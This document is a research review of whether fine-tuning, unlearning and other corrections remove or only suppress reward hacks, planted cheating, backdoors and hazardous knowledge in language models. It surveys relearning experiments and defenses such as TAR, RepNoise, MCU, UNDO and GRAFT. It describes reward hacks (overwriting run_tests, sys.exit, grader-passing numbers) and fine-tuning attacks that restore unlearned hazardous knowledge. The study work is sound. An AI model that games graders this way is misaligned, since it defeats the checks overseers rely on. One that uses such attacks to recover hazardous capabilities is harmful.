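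Zhou's relearned facts also had an advantage that peaked within a few updates and then faded, so an early lead is plausible. But whether the lead appears depends on the grader. For the later version of the study, He and colleagues had three other language models grade the answers. After 500 examples, one of the three also rated the SFT-corrected model more misaligned than the untouched one (13.9% against 5.6%), while the other two rated it less misaligned (15.1% against 18.0%, and 19.8% against 48.0%). All three rated it less misaligned from 2,000 examples on.

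The preprint also suggests that correction by RL can suppress a behavior without addressing it. The researchers took a model that followed hints and also inserted security flaws into code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. Correcting only the coding fault with PEARL cut the cheating on hints from 89.9% to 1.2%, while SFT on the same coding data left it at 88.2%. PEARL's training data here contained no hinted questions, so it probably didn't erase what the model had learned about them. More likely, the model learned a general tendency to do the task properly that overrode the cheating.

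Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, found something similar with SFT. He took models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice and briefly trained them on good advice. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 12.5 percentage points more than the same amount of ordinary chat data did. Good answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the original ones, according to two of three judges, so the retraining probably doesn't work by erasing the bad examples one by one.

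### A match with clean models

A 2026 project on hidden objectives reached a more optimistic conclusion, but without a relearning test of this kind. The researchers trained three open models to follow planted answers in multiple-choice questions, cued by grading code, metadata or an authority's opinion. They then tried to correct the models with five training methods, and only SFT worked reliably. Preference training with DPO usually left the exploit rate near 100%. RL often failed because every sampled answer followed the cue, which left no differences in reward to learn from.

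After correction by SFT, the models followed the planted answer about as often as models that had never been trained to cheat.

| Cue | Never trained to cheat | Trained to cheat, then corrected by SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Grading code | 33.0% | 34.3% |
| Metadata | 40.0% | 26.4% |
| Authority's opinion | 44.0% | 29.4% |

The researchers concluded that SFT had erased the hidden objective rather than suppressed it. But the table compares only the models' current behavior. Lee and colleagues' models matched their oracle far more closely than this and still relearned the lost skill much faster than the oracle learned it. Equal exploit rates are a good starting point for a relearning test but can't replace it.

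The match is also fairly loose. For two of the cues, the corrected models' rates were about 14 percentage points lower than the clean models'. The researchers call the rates statistically indistinguishable, but the corrected models' results varied so much between runs that the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. In a larger set of runs on separate questions, the SFT-corrected models followed the planted answer 47% of the time on average.

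Erasure is even harder to judge when the untouched model already cheats often. GPT-OSS-20B followed the grading-code cue 91.5% of the time before it was trained to cheat, and training raised that only to 98.5%. SFT then cut it to 9.5%. SFT therefore didn't return the model to its original state, and most of the cheating it suppressed was there from the start. He et al. measured only 26.1% for the same untouched model, but they used different questions and counted only those it answered correctly without the hint.

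The project included further training after the correction, on new questions with correct answers. More SFT lowered the exploit rate further, from 47% to 33% on average. RL that rewarded correct answers also lowered it, while DPO raised it slightly. These runs show that the correction can survive ordinary training, at least when that training favors honest answers, but none of them reintroduced the original pressure to exploit.

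The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they knew exactly what they had planted and corrected it with the same kind of questions and the right answers. SFT is also known to make models forget earlier training, so its success here may not carry over to a fault whose source is unknown. The researchers already have the clean and corrected models, so they could retrain both on the original cheating examples to test whether the corrected ones relearn to cheat faster.

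## Whether details that were not retaught come back

Even with good comparison models, relearning speed is only indirect evidence of what a model kept. A more direct test is to retrain the model on part of what it lost and see whether the rest returns. If the model then produces details of the old behavior that were absent from the retraining data and that nobody could guess from it, those details must already have been in the weights. For this test, the tester needs to know how often a model without those details would guess them correctly, but not how fast it would learn them.

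Hu and colleagues retrained a model on one book by an invented author and recovered the title of the author's other book, "Le Petit Sultan", which the retraining had not included. The effect is much older than language models.

### Rehearsing part of a damaged memory

Hinton and Sejnowski first described the effect in 1986, in a type of neural network called a Boltzmann machine. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, then analyzed it in a small layered network. They used 100 pairs of random ten-digit binary strings and taught the network to produce the second string of each pair when given the first. Knowing some of the pairs didn't help in working out the others.

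Next they taught the network five new pairs without rehearsing the 100 old ones, which damaged its memory of all the old pairs. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, its memory of the other 50 at first improved almost as much. This was true of the pairs left out even when they retrained it on only ten.

The network stores each pair across many weights, which the pairs share. Learning the new pairs moved these weights away from their old values. Retraining on some of the old pairs pushes all of the weights back toward those values, which also improves performance on the other old pairs.

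Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network with no hidden layer. Retraining one pair a little improves another pair, on average, by a quarter as much as retraining that other pair directly would. If 50 pairs are in the retraining set, the improvement in an untrained pair, as a share of the improvement in a retrained one, starts at

(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

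The same formula gives 0.77 for ten pairs. The effect shrinks as retraining continues, so a tester who looks only at the end could miss it.

Some of this improvement could be generalization, which would also occur in a network that had never learned the pairs. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, separated generalization from recovery. In networks with a hidden layer, unrehearsed items recovered even without generalization, and the amount of recovery matched how far the weights had moved back toward their old values.

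### Free-lunch learning

Stone and Jupp (2007) proved in *Free-Lunch Learning* that this kind of recovery is to be expected in simple linear networks. The "free lunch" is the part of the memory that comes back without being retaught.

In the simplest case, a network has two weights and can be drawn as a point on a plane. The points that satisfy each association form a straight line, so a network that has learned two associations is where their lines cross. Forgetting moves the point a fixed distance in a random direction, and relearning the second association moves it to the nearest point on the second line. From most starting positions, relearning also brings the point closer to the first line. The chance of this is 68%, averaged over all pairs of associations.

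The chance rises toward certainty in large networks, provided that the number of associations grows in proportion to the number of weights. To see how much returns, let v be the difference between the damaged weights and the old ones. Relearning n₂ associations removes the part of v that lies along their inputs. If v points in a random direction among n weights, that part makes up n₂/n of its squared length on average. The expected squared error on the other associations falls by the same fraction:

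expected share of the error removed = n₂ / n

When a network with 100 weights relearns 90 associations, its error on the associations it was not retaught falls by 90%. With 1,000 weights, that error would fall by only 9%. Unlike the early improvement that Hinton and Plaut saw, this recovery remains after the network has fully relearned the retrained set.

The associations don't need to resemble each other for this to happen. Stone and Jupp give the example of a person who has forgotten both French and how to unicycle. If the same neurons stored both, relearning to unicycle might improve the person's French. The evidence in people is mixed. In one experiment, participants learned a scrambled keyboard layout and partly forgot it, and relearning some of the letters improved their memory of the rest. Other studies did not find this effect.

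Whether details that were not retaught come back depends on how the forgetting happened. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, replaced the random drift with decay, shrinking every weight toward zero by the same factor. Relearning some associations then made the others worse on average. Uniform decay makes all the network's answers too small by the same factor, but the correction that restores the relearned answers depends only on those answers, so it affects the others like random noise.

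Associations that were not retaught can fail to return even when the network has not lost them. For example, a network whose weights have all been halved has lost nothing, since doubling them would restore every answer exactly. But retraining it on half of the associations would make the other half worse, and a tester might conclude that they were gone.

### Retraining on unrelated facts

Deeb and Roger used the same idea to test unlearning in Llama 3 8B, an open language model. They put together multiple-choice questions on facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the year Pac-Man came out (1980) and the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975).

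The researchers made the model unlearn all the facts in a collection, retrained it on 628 of the questions, and tested it on the other 157. Three of the collections covered knowledge from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and hazardous biology and cybersecurity. For the exam questions, they put each group of subjects entirely in either the retraining set or the test set. They removed near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill instead of a fact from the hazardous biology and cybersecurity collection.

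The three unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set. Deeb and Roger limited the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

where both accuracies are on the withheld questions, after the same retraining. For pretrained knowledge, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method. Most of what the model had seemed to lose was still there.

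The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 80%, the retrained model would have scored about 70%, and its lead over guessing would be a little over four-fifths of the original's. That is still far more than the model could have learned about these facts by retraining on unrelated ones.

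Free-lunch learning probably doesn't explain a recovery this large. If unlearning had added random noise to all eight billion weights, the formula n₂/n would predict that relearning 628 facts removes less than a ten-millionth of the error on the others. This is only a rough estimate because the formula is for linear networks, but the actual recovery is far larger. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* proposes a shared inhibitor, which is a more likely explanation.

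That paper also shows how to prevent the recovery. Its method unlearns one group of facts while keeping the others, then adds the next group, and so on. This should give the groups partly separate inhibitors. With three groups, A, B and C, relearning B improved performance on C but not on A. A tester who retrained on B and checked only A would have seen no recovery, even though the method was designed to add another layer of suppression rather than erase A. Deeb and Roger likewise expect their test to fail if each fact is hidden in a different place in the model.

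### Facts added by fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger's fourth collection paired random names with random birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. When they retrained a model that had never learned any of these facts, it got at most 31.2% of the withheld birth years right, not much above the 25% expected from guessing. The facts were therefore as independent of one another as intended.

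The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but below 35% after gradient ascent and after training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so the model recovered little of the knowledge after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one dataset of this kind.

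An earlier version of the experiment had led to the opposite conclusion. Retraining seemed to recover the forgotten information, but some names appeared in the data more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them and most of the recovery disappeared for the same two methods, so a few duplicates can evidently change the result of such a test.

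Another experiment suggests that the test can find fine-tuned facts when they are still there. Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held everything it had learned. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the targeted birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of those birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The low recovery in the main experiment is therefore some evidence that those two methods removed most of the birthdays.

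Fine-tuned facts are sometimes harder to remove. A small project used versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned facts about TOFU's 200 invented authors and then unlearned 20 of them. Retraining on two of the 20 raised the average probability of correct answers about the other 18 from 0.21 to 0.46 after one unlearning method, and from 0.001 to 0.26 after RMU. In a model that had never learned about the 20, the same retraining lowered the probability from 0.12 to 0.09. The RMU model started far below this never-taught model, so part of its rise may reflect repaired output, but it ended well above the never-taught model.

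These results matter for model organisms because researchers plant faults in them by fine-tuning, just as He and colleagues planted the hints. If fine-tuned changes are often shallow, a correction that removes a planted fault might only suppress one that draws on pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) raises the same concern about models that process both images and text. It argues that invented facts are relatively isolated, so unlearning may only need to reverse the fine-tuning, while pretrained knowledge may be tangled up with other things the model should keep.

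In a reward hack learned in RL, the habit of using a particular trick may be as shallow as an invented birthday, but the coding skill behind it and the idea of cheating a test come from pretraining. A planted fault is therefore probably easier to correct than a reward hack. If the planted fault's details come back, that is a bad sign for the correction method, but even a method that prevents this may still fail on a hack that a model learned by itself.

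### Forgotten images that return without being retaught

All of these tests retrain the model on some of the forgotten material, but this may be unnecessary. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found that their image classifiers recovered nearly all the forgotten images after training only on retained ones.

The researchers chose 500 unusual images for the classifier to forget, because a classifier usually has to memorize such images to label them correctly. It can recognize a typical photograph of an airplane whether or not that photograph was in its training data, so a correct label would not be evidence that it had memorized the photograph. The unusual images serve the same purpose as the random birthdays.

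In a second version, the 500 unusual images came from all ten classes instead of only airplanes. The researchers included 100 of them in the retraining and tested the classifiers on the other 400. A classifier trained from scratch without the 500 images did not improve, since learning one odd image does little to help classify another. Several of the unlearned classifiers again reached nearly 100% accuracy.

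Hinton and Plaut's explanation may also account for why training on retained images brings back the forgotten ones. The retained images helped shape the original weights, so training on them again could pull the weights back toward their old values. Two findings fit this explanation. Recovery was slightly weaker when the researchers used new images from the same classes instead of the retained ones. And the methods that resisted recovery best were those that had moved the weights furthest from the original model, for example by adding random noise to every weight. These methods also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images the most.

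The experiments used small classifiers, and remembering the label of an unusual photograph is much simpler than knowing how to cheat on a test. But related effects occur in other settings. Harvey and Stone (1995) reported in *Unicycling Helps Your French* that a network can recover old associations while it learns an unrelated task. In an informal experiment with unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, training on school math problems raised the RMU version's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 28% to 70%, close to the original model's 73%. Its general knowledge score fell slightly, so the model hadn't simply become better at answering questions. However, many of its explanations did not support its answers, so the multiple-choice score probably exaggerates the recovery.

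A tester should therefore try ordinary coding data before any retraining on the hack.

### Arbitrary details in reward hacks

This kind of test is harder to run on reward hacks, because hacks are usually guessable. Deeb and Roger say that their method doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, since a skill is hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

Suppose a model learned to overwrite run_tests and to call sys.exit, and a correction stopped it from doing either. The tester retrains it only on overwriting, and it starts calling sys.exit as well. This proves little about what survived the correction, because a capable coding model that has just learned one way to cheat could generalize to a similar one without retaining anything from its original training. When EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on some kinds of hack, the model began using other kinds that the training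 data did not contain. Beigi and colleagues' model likewise concentrated on whichever loophole remained open.

The tester can get around this by giving each hack a detail that is impossible to guess. For example, a flawed grader might pass any answer that includes a particular four-digit number in a comment, with a different number for each type of problem:

| Type of problem | Number that makes the grader pass the answer | In the retraining data? |
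|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 4827 | Yes |
| Text processing | 1196 | No |
| Dates | 7350 | No |
| Graphs | 2904 | No |

RL alone would be very unlikely to find these numbers, so the tester would first teach them with a few SFT examples and then let RL reward their use. The tester would next correct all four hacks, using honest solutions that never mention the numbers. Finally, the tester would retrain the model on the sorting hack and give it problems of the other three types.

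If the model writes 4827 in its answers to text-processing problems, it has generalized from the retraining data, as a model that had never hacked might well do. If it writes 1196, the model must have retained the number through the correction, because the chance of guessing it is one in 10,000. The tester would see this difference even if both models relearned the sorting hack at the same speed.

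Each model in the study should have different numbers. Then 1196 is the old answer for only one model, and the tester can check whether only that model favors it. This comes close to measuring what Deeb and Roger mean by removal, since it tests whether a different number would have led to predictably different weights. It also guards against accidental clues, such as a number being common in code. The tester can detect a memory too weak to show up in the model's answers by comparing the probability the model assigns to 1196 with the probabilities it assigns to other four-digit numbers.

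Based on the earlier experiments, the tester should measure the withheld hacks often from the start of retraining, because recovery may be strongest early on. The tester could also repeat the test with three hacks retaught and one withheld, since reteaching a single hack may not be enough to undo a correction that covers all four. As a positive control, the tester could follow Deeb and Roger and teach the numbers in the first half of the layers, then correct the model in the second half. This would check that the test detects numbers that are known to be there.

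If the number comes back, the model retained a detail of the hack, but not necessarily a tendency to cheat. It could have stored 1196 as a fact about text-processing problems and developed a tendency to use it only during the retraining. To test for this, the tester could retrain another copy of the corrected model on harmless facts about the sorting grader, including its number, without any examples of cheating. If that copy then starts using 1196 to pass text-processing problems, the tendency to cheat has survived along with the number.

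Nobody appears to have published a test like this on reward hacks as of December 2026. The closest work concerns backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave in a planted way. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model to ignore one backdoor also made it ignore others, and describes this as the model learning to ignore backdoors in general. If corrections for reward hacking work the same way, retraining one hack might reverse the general lesson and bring back the other hacks, along with their numbers.

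## Whether slow relearning shows removal

If a hack has been removed from a model, the model should take about as long to relearn it as a comparable model that never hacked would take to learn it. But slow relearning doesn't prove removal, because a barrier may be slowing it while most of what produced the hack is still in the weights. PEARL, for example, delayed the return of misaligned answers by having a model practice recovering from bad starts, which doesn't require the model to forget how to misbehave.

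Researchers have deliberately built barriers to relearning, mainly to stop people from retraining published models to help with weapons. In several cases, later tests showed that a model had kept far more of the targeted capability than its slow relearning suggested.

### Practice against simulated retraining

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, prepared a model for retraining by simulating it. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that has already unlearned some hazardous knowledge and then repeats these steps:

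1. It fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as someone trying to recover the knowledge would.
2. It measures how uncertain the retrained copy is about each next token of hazardous text.
3. It adjusts the original model so that a copy retrained in the same way would be more uncertain.
4. In the same update, it trains the original on harmless text to preserve its other abilities.

To find out exactly how a change to the original would affect the retrained copy, TAR would have to trace the change through all 64 steps. It uses an approximation instead, computing the gradient at the copy's weights and applying it to the original's. If θ stands for the original weights, the update is

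θ ← θ − η (λ g_copy + g_retain)

Here η is the learning rate, g_copy is the gradient of a loss that falls as the retrained copy becomes more uncertain, g_retain is the gradient that preserves other abilities, and λ sets the balance between the two gradients.

The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting model with 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would score 25%.

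| Model | Biosecurity, before attacks | Biosecurity, average after attacks | General knowledge, before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

A tester could easily conclude from these averages that TAR had removed most of the knowledge. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals, which are closer to a reward hack because they are a habit rather than a set of facts. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it.

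### Resistance that vanishes with new settings

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of these attacks on the published TAR model, using the original code and running each attack five times with different random seeds. The original study had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third restored accuracy to about 45%. In the new tests, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% accuracy for every attack.

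Qi and colleagues then examined why some runs failed. In those runs, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply, probably because oversized updates damaged the model. Fine-tuning often begins with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually. When they lengthened the warmup from 30 steps to 100 and lowered the learning rate gradually afterwards, the spike largely disappeared and the attack reliably restored most of the accuracy. TAR's resistance therefore seems to have come largely from making the start of retraining unstable.

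Retraining on TAR's own retain set also restored most of the lost accuracy. This was the strongest evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the retain set should not contain what the model had unlearned. The accuracy of an earlier version of the TAR model rose above 45% without any retraining when the researchers put the questions in Llama's chat format and read the model's full answers instead of comparing the probabilities of the answer letters.

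RepNoise, a defense that trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions into noise, had similar problems. Its creators reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid much of the protection.

A tester who wants to know what the weights contain can learn a lot from the fastest of five relearning runs, even if the others are slow, as long as a model that never had the knowledge wouldn't learn it equally fast in a lucky run. A developer who worries about accidental reversal could reasonably care more about the average.

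### Flat regions around the corrected weights

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) applies to unlearning, needs no simulated fine-tuning run. It looks for the small weight change that would do most to undo the unlearning, then trains the model so that even this change does little. The training solves

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)

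where L is the unlearning loss, δ is a change to the weights, and ρ is the largest change considered. The weights end up in a flat region, where small changes barely affect the outputs.

Retraining may only have to move the weights out of this region to restore the behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the region extends a distance of 1 from the corrected weights and that each retraining step moves the weights by 0.02. Retraining then needs at least 50 steps to leave the region, and SAM guarantees nothing outside it. The behavior might barely return for 50 steps and then come back quickly, so a tester who stopped at step 40 would see almost perfect resistance.

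Lee and colleagues compared several methods after 40 and 500 steps of relearning and found that both SAM and RepNoise lost much of their protection as the retraining got stronger. In another comparison, Xiao, Xu and colleagues found that SAM reduced recovery slightly but inconsistently, and often weakened other abilities.

### Minor Component Unlearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for changes to a model that retraining reverses slowly. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to break down how the activations varied. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor components accounted for the rest. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the activations along the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes,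 but a much smaller share of the changes along minor components.

They derive this pattern from a simplified, linear model of training. After T steps of relearning, the share of the change along component k that has been reversed is roughly

1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that component and c is a constant. If c σₖ² is 0.1 for a dominant component, 30 steps reverse 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, 30 steps reverse only 3%, and reaching 95% takes 3,000 steps. On this formula, a change along a minor component could be as reversible as any other but take a hundred times as long to reverse. The researchers also argue that relearning may never reliably reverse such changes, because the gradients along minor components differ between examples and tend to cancel out.

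Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average activation direction and the most dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts mainly on the minor components. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure, which retrains the model on most of the forgotten questions and tests it on the others. The table shows results for cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%. MLP Breaking unlearns by pushing the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions. CIR is an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates.

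| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The full combination left accuracy only a few points above guessing, and general knowledge barely changed, falling from 65.1% to 64.7%. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU helped little without it. On questions about the years of historical events, accuracy after relearning was 30.9% with the full combination and 51.5% with MLP Breaking alone.

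These figures are impressive for a method that doesn't retrain the model from scratch, but Deeb and Roger's test may be poorly suited to MCU, because the test can miss facts that are each hidden separately. MCU is designed to concentrate its changes in the directions that the facts share least. We would therefore expect little recovery whether MCU had removed the facts or hidden each one separately.

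Xiao and colleagues suggest that minor components store details specific to each example. If so, scrambling those components might destroy the facts. A tester could find out more by retraining directly on the withheld facts and comparing the speed with that of a model that never knew them.

### Resistance without any removal

A model can resist retraining even if nobody has tried to remove anything from it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a constitution with five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then used RL to reward both the original and the constitution-trained models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps, the share of these requests that received a seriously harmful answer had risen from 8% to 82% in the original model, but had reached only 60% in the constitution-trained models.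 The rates were about equal after 120 steps.

The slowdown was about as large in a model whose constitution left out the rule against harm. So training can make a behavior slower to learn even when it isn't aimed at that behavior. The character-trained models also started out giving fewer harmful answers, which may explain part of the delay, since RL has less to reinforce when a behavior is rare.

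The same character training gave uneven protection against reward hacking. After RL in coding environments that rewarded hacks, the character-trained models learned to hack similar coding tasks. But on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it used words like "grateful", they hacked about half as often as the original model did after the same RL. Models trained with two constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules differed in hacking by no more than repeated runs of the same training did.

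A model can also resist RL by exploring too little during training.

### Damaging the weights and rebuilding them

Slow relearning is more convincing evidence of removal when there is an independent reason to think the old basis of the behavior is gone. A large change to the weights is one such reason. In Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, the methods that moved the weights furthest from the original model resisted recovery best.

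Lee and colleagues' UNDO method makes such a change deliberately. It starts from a model that no longer shows the unwanted ability and damages a copy of it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β scales the noise. For example, with α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. UNDO then trains the damaged copy to imitate the outputs of the unlearned model until the copy has recovered at least 95% of that model's performance on the retained tasks or has gone through the pretraining data once.

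The researchers scored resistance to relearning on a scale where 0 means no better than unlearning alone and 1 means as resistant as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. More damage (a higher α) increased both resistance and the amount of training needed to repair the model. A small amount of damage helped when the model had to unlearn Korean, but α had to reach about 0.55 before it made much difference for multiplication and division. At its strongest, UNDO matched the filtered model's resistance using 60–80% of the compute needed to train from scratch. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the imitation stage can use unlabeled text.

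Those results come from small models with at most 500 steps of relearning. The evidence for a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, is weaker. The researchers shrank its weights by a quarter, added no noise, and repaired it with 0.015% as much data as its original pretraining used. UNDO still slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered general-knowledge scores by 4.88 percentage points on average, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Shrinking weights is also a poor way to erase information; in Stone and Jupp's simple networks, for instance, halving every weight erases none.

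Using UNDO on a reward hacker could also pass the hacking on to the rebuilt model, which learns from the corrected model's outputs. If the corrected model still hacks in 3% of its answers, the rebuilt model will probably learn to hack too. RL could then reinforce those hacks, even if the rebuilt model had inherited nothing else from the old weights.

### Training without the knowledge

A model that never learned something has nothing to recover, so its learning speed is a baseline for judging slow relearning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by discarding every document that contained at least two terms from a list. A more selective version used a small classifier to choose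 which to keep from some of the flagged documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute and didn't noticeably reduce unrelated abilities.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best defenses added after training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still not much for a determined attacker. The recoveries in Qi and colleagues' tests look very fast by comparison. The TAR model regained most of its accuracy within 1,000 steps, although differences in model and batch size make the comparison rough.

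The researchers also fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, a test that many barriers fail, and the models' hazardous knowledge didn't increase. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that trains a full-knowledge model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text.

One attack, which added an optimized disturbance to the activations without changing the weights, worked surprisingly well on the filtered models. It raised their scores on multiple-choice questions but not on questions without answer options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests, so a tester who used only such questions could have mistaken the higher scores for evidence of hidden knowledge.

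The models had lost facts but could still use them when supplied, and they answered hazardous biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. A coding model trained without any mention of overwriting tests might likewise overwrite them after one explanation. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't correct a model that has already learned to hack.

### Putting the hack in separable weights

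Gradient routing lets developers plan for removal without identifying all the unwanted data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applies it during pretraining by letting examples labeled as unwanted update only a designated set of weights, which developers can later delete. In a model trained on Wikipedia, deleting those weights removed knowledge of biology and damaged other knowledge less than filtering out biology articles did. Unwanted examples that nobody had labeled also updated mostly the designated weights, so the method tolerated labeling mistakes.

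GRAFT, a method Ward and colleagues published in October 2026, applies the same idea to reward hacking. Deleting its forget adapter cut hacking to nearly zero. Whatever the deleted weights held is gone, but we don't know what the model learned elsewhere, because answers that the monitor doesn't flag update both adapters.

Ward and colleagues suggest several reasons why undetected hacks might not accumulate in the retain adapter. A model already using a detectable hack gains little by finding another. When it does use an undetected hack, the update may mostly strengthen features that the forget adapter already has. They describe their evidence for the second explanation as weak.

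Another of their experiments shows that GRAFT can suppress behavior as well as remove it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding examples, half of which contained hacks, and labeled only a fifth of those hacks for GRAFT. They then deleted the forget adapter and instructed the model to hack. It hacked in none of 99 test tasks, compared with about 30% for the original model. The original weights were frozen, so whatever had produced the original model's hacking was still there, and the retain adapter must have been suppressing it.

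Deletion can also remove useful skills, because the forget adapter learns from honest answers too. GRAFT often performed worse on the intended task than an ordinary penalty. In two of six small test environments, performance fell to almost zero when the researchers skipped the retain adapter's separate training.

The published experiments don't appear to include a relearning test, but GRAFT would suit one well. After deleting the forget adapter, a tester could put the model back in the flawed environment and compare how long it and the starting model take to start hacking. If the forget adapter held all of the learned hacking, the two times should be about equal. If the model with the deleted adapter started sooner, that would suggest that some of the hacking had leaked into the retain adapter, unless the model's improved coding skill explained the difference.

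### A pattern that would favor removal

If a corrected model relearns a hack much more slowly than a matched never-hacked model learns it, that is a warning sign, because it means the correction added resistance or caused damage. That resistance could hide a head start left over from the old hack. The two effects might even cancel out under one set of conditions, so that both models learn the hack at the same speed, but they are unlikely to cancel out under many.

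A tester therefore needs to vary the retraining:

| Retraining | Expected after removal | Possible with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| On the old hack, with different learning rates, warmups and data orders | About the reference model's speed each time | Slow in some runs and fast in others |
| On the old hack, for much longer | A curve like the reference model's throughout | Little change at first, then a sudden return |
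| On ordinary coding data | No more hacking than in the reference model | The old hack returns |
| On some of the old hacks | Arbitrary details of the others stay lost | Some of those details return |
| On an unrelated trick | Normal learning speed | Slow learning here too |

The reference model should go through the same retraining in every case, with separate comparisons for RL and SFT.

If an arbitrary detail returns without being retaught, or if the hack returns after harmless training that doesn't produce it in the reference model, the correction left something behind, even if relearning was slow in the other tests. If neither returns, that is weaker evidence of removal, because a barrier might survive every kind of retraining the tester tried.

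Suppose the reference model needs about 160 steps of RL to start overwriting run_tests. One corrected model takes between 140 and 180 steps at every learning rate, shows no sign of the hack after ordinary coding training, and learns an unrelated trick at the normal speed. The best explanation would be that the hack was removed, relative to the reference model. Another corrected model takes 600 steps at the usual learning rate but only 30 with a longer warmup. The 600-step result makes it look more thoroughly corrected than the first model, but the 30-step result suggests that most of the hack was still there.
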